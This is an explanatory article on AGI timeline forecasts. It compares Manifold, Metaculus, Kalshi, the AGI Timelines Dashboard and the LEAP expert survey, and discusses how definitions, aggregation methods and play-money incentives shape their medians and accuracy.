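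The ladder's rules changed after people had bet on it. Its creator deleted their account, and traders then argued over whether the markets should follow a Turing test, a definition based on remote workers or the original description. Since 2 November 2025, the ladder has partly followed the specific-year market. If that market resolves to No for 2027 and every earlier year, the ladder's rung for AGI before 2028 also resolves to No. If any of those years resolves to Yes, moderators examine the case more closely. The rung's probability should therefore be no higher than the sum of the probabilities for the specific years up to 2027, but it can be lower.

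### Play money and distant deadlines

Mana earns no bank interest, but traders who tie it up in a distant question can't use it in other markets. In April 2025, the rung for AGI before 2048 was at 90%. A trader who thought the true probability was 80% could buy a No share for 10 mana with a 20% chance of receiving 100, and so expect to double the stake. Over nearly 23 years, this is a return of only 3.1% a year. A skilled trader can probably earn more on questions that resolve next month, so few people have a reason to correct a ten-point error in a distant rung.

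The trader could sell earlier if other people came to agree, but Manifold might also cancel the market and reverse everyone's gains. Traders raised this objection when moderators discussed the ladder's rules.

Play money removes most of the hedging motive, because people can't use mana to cover living expenses. The value of mana should also depend little on whether AGI makes people richer, which keeps the ratio R in the conversion to real-world probabilities close to 1. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, last updated in January 2024, notes that users could buy mana with real money and donate it to charity but could not withdraw it. Manifold later added separate markets with cash prizes, and their odds can differ from those of the play-money versions.

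### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus asks each forecaster for a whole probability distribution over dates. It then combines these into a community prediction with a model that gives forecasters different weights, according to AI Impacts. The simplest combination of this kind is a weighted average of the cumulative distributions,

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t),

where the weights sum to 1. Because no individual's cumulative probability falls over time, the average cannot fall either, and there are no contradictions to repair.

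Metaculus forecasts also have no gaps between rungs, and they give an explicit probability for the tail. In a copy from February 2025, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030, quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038, and a 1.7% probability after 2199. Kalshi's thirteen-date ladder didn't show how the 39% probability after its last deadline was spread over later dates.

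A combined distribution is wide for two reasons. Each forecaster is unsure, and forecasters disagree with one another:

total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Unlike a contract price, a survey can separate these. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all its questions.

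Metaculus forecasters have no financial stake, so they can't correct other people's forecasts by betting against them. If forecasts are weighted equally, one forecaster among 1,900 can change the combined probability for a date by at most about 0.05 percentage points, however strong their evidence. On Manifold, one trader spent 4,000 mana on No and moved the probability of AGI before 2026 from 10% to 5%. Such a trade can make the price more or less accurate, depending on how well informed the trader is.

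Reputation also fails as a reward in some outcomes. In a list of questions current by late July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. A forecaster who gave a higher figure and was right would be dead, and so could not benefit from a better reputation.

### The AGI Timelines Dashboard

Nathan Young built the AGI Timelines Dashboard, which combines forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi. (Scene Wiki's *Nathan Young* describes his forecasting work.) On 23 May 2026, the dashboard's forecast for AGI was 2031, with an 80% interval from 2027 to 2043, according to *Timeline* (2026), a collection of AGI forecasts on a personal website.

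Each source needs a different calculation to produce a comparable date. Metaculus publishes a median. The headline figure on a Manifold year market is a mean, so an analyst has to find the median by adding the probabilities for successive years until they reach 50%. For Kalshi's OpenAI ladder, the median depends on the curve the analyst assumes.

*Timeline* warns that the dashboard mixes differently worded questions. Averaging their cumulative probabilities still produces a valid distribution, but it is for the date on which a randomly chosen definition is met. The result depends on which questions the analyst includes. Metaculus's July figures give a probability of just over 75% for "weakly general" AI by the start of 2030, and about 42% for general AI, which has stricter criteria. In June, Kalshi put the probability of OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 at 45%. The average of the three is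 54%, which puts the combined median before 2030. Without the weakly general question, the average is about 44% and the median falls in 2030 or later.

The 80% interval has a similar problem. Part of its width comes from differences between definitions, which would remain even if everyone knew exactly how AI will develop.

### Current medians

The latest expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel also had to agree that such a system existed.

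The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens by then, the experts' median year is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 0.8, as in the calculation for an OpenAI announcement that may never come, gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057, seven years later than the conditional median.

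Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses another recent definition, which scores an AI on ten equally weighted categories of cognitive ability. GPT-5 scored 58%. On 14 December 2025, the market had 44% for 2030 and 60% for 2032. The rules count only years after the release date, so these are the probabilities of release before each year begins, and the median is about October 2030. Reading "by 2030" as "by the end of 2030" would put the median a year too late.

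| Forecast | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, by late July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, with easier criteria | September 2027 |
| Kalshi, early April 2026 | Any company announces AGI | May 2028 |
| Manifold, December 2025 | A score above 95% on the Hendrycks definition | October 2030 |
| Metaculus, by late July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, a robotics test and two benchmarks | November 2030 |
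| Dashboard, 23 May 2026 | A mixture of definitions | 2031 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | LEAP's definition | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | LEAP's definition | 2050, if before 2100 |

### Definitions, forecasters and methods

Some pairs of forecasts differ in only one respect, which helps to separate the causes of this spread. Metaculus's two questions use the same method and have similar numbers of forecasters, but they define AGI differently. Their medians are three years and two months apart, so the definition matters even within one site.

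The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. According to *Timeline*, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI had a median of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year gap seems to come from how people react to the wording.

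In the LEAP survey, which put the same questions to different groups, experts and superforecasters gave AGI dates only three years apart. The median forecast for when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's general AI question and its criteria to compare methods. In April 2026, the mean forecast of its 23 traders was 2036.4. A month earlier, the Metaculus median was September 2032, according to a copy of the page at Longterm Wiki. The two groups may still have agreed, because comparing a mean with a median could account for the whole gap of almost four years. A lognormal curve fitted to Metaculus's July quartiles has a mean more than six years after its median.

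The forecasts also depend on the snapshot date. On 26 February 2026, Metaculus's median for general AI was April 2033, and by late July it was November 2030. In about five weeks, its median for weakly general AI moved almost ten months earlier, from June 2028 to September 2027.

None of these comparisons explains why LEAP's experts gave a date about 17 years later than Metaculus's in spring 2026. LEAP requires competence in every non-physical occupation at a limited cost, whereas Metaculus requires a robot that can assemble a model car but only two benchmark scores. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance at 76% that the question's creator would not consider the system that satisfies Metaculus to be AGI, though only seven people had traded.

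The groups may also hold different views about AI. In a 2022 tournament described by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave about a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, while Metaculus's forecast was a 50% chance by 2040. Separating the two causes would require asking LEAP's panel and Metaculus's forecasters the same question at the same time.

### Comparing the accuracy of play money, cash and polls

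Few AGI forecasts have reached their deadlines, but some made in February 2025 can now be scored. The blog Forecasting AI Futures recorded probabilities for three events in 2025, none of which happened.

| Forecast in February 2025 | Probability | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 27% | 0.073 |
| Kalshi: OpenAI announces AGI in 2025 | 24% | 0.058 |
| Manifold: AGI arrives before 2026 | 14% | 0.020 |

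Manifold had the smallest error, but its question required a real AGI, which is a harder condition to meet than an announcement. The three forecasts also provide little more evidence than a single observation would.

Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability, and that it outperformed all other prediction markets in the 2022 US midterm elections. But forecasters get far more feedback on elections than on AGI. In Yang's comparison of platforms, Manifold and Metaculus erred in opposite directions, so the lack of real money does not produce one consistent bias.

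Play-money traders and survey panels have both underestimated the pace of AI progress. Manifold's traders, like Polymarket's, underestimated the FrontierMath results. LEAP's experts expected the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results also outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts in an earlier wave.

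Metaculus forecasters have predicted AGI too early at least once. In December 2024, their forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a 25% chance by 10 September 2025 and a median of 11 December 2026. The question was still open in late July 2026, and the median had moved nine months later. It is not a serious error when an event given a 25% chance does not happen, but this case shows that forecasters who underestimate benchmark progress do not necessarily predict AGI too late.

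Manifold's traders have also lowered their probability of AGI before 2028, from 47% in February 2025 to 14% in November and 15% in May 2026. Kalshi's contract on any company announcing AGI by the same deadline had a midpoint of about 45 cents in April. If every AGI that met Manifold's definition also led to an announcement that counted on Kalshi, the 30-point gap would be the probability of an announcement without such an AGI. The gap could also reflect disagreement between the two groups of traders. Arbitrage cannot close it, because traders cannot use winnings in mana to cover losses in dollars.
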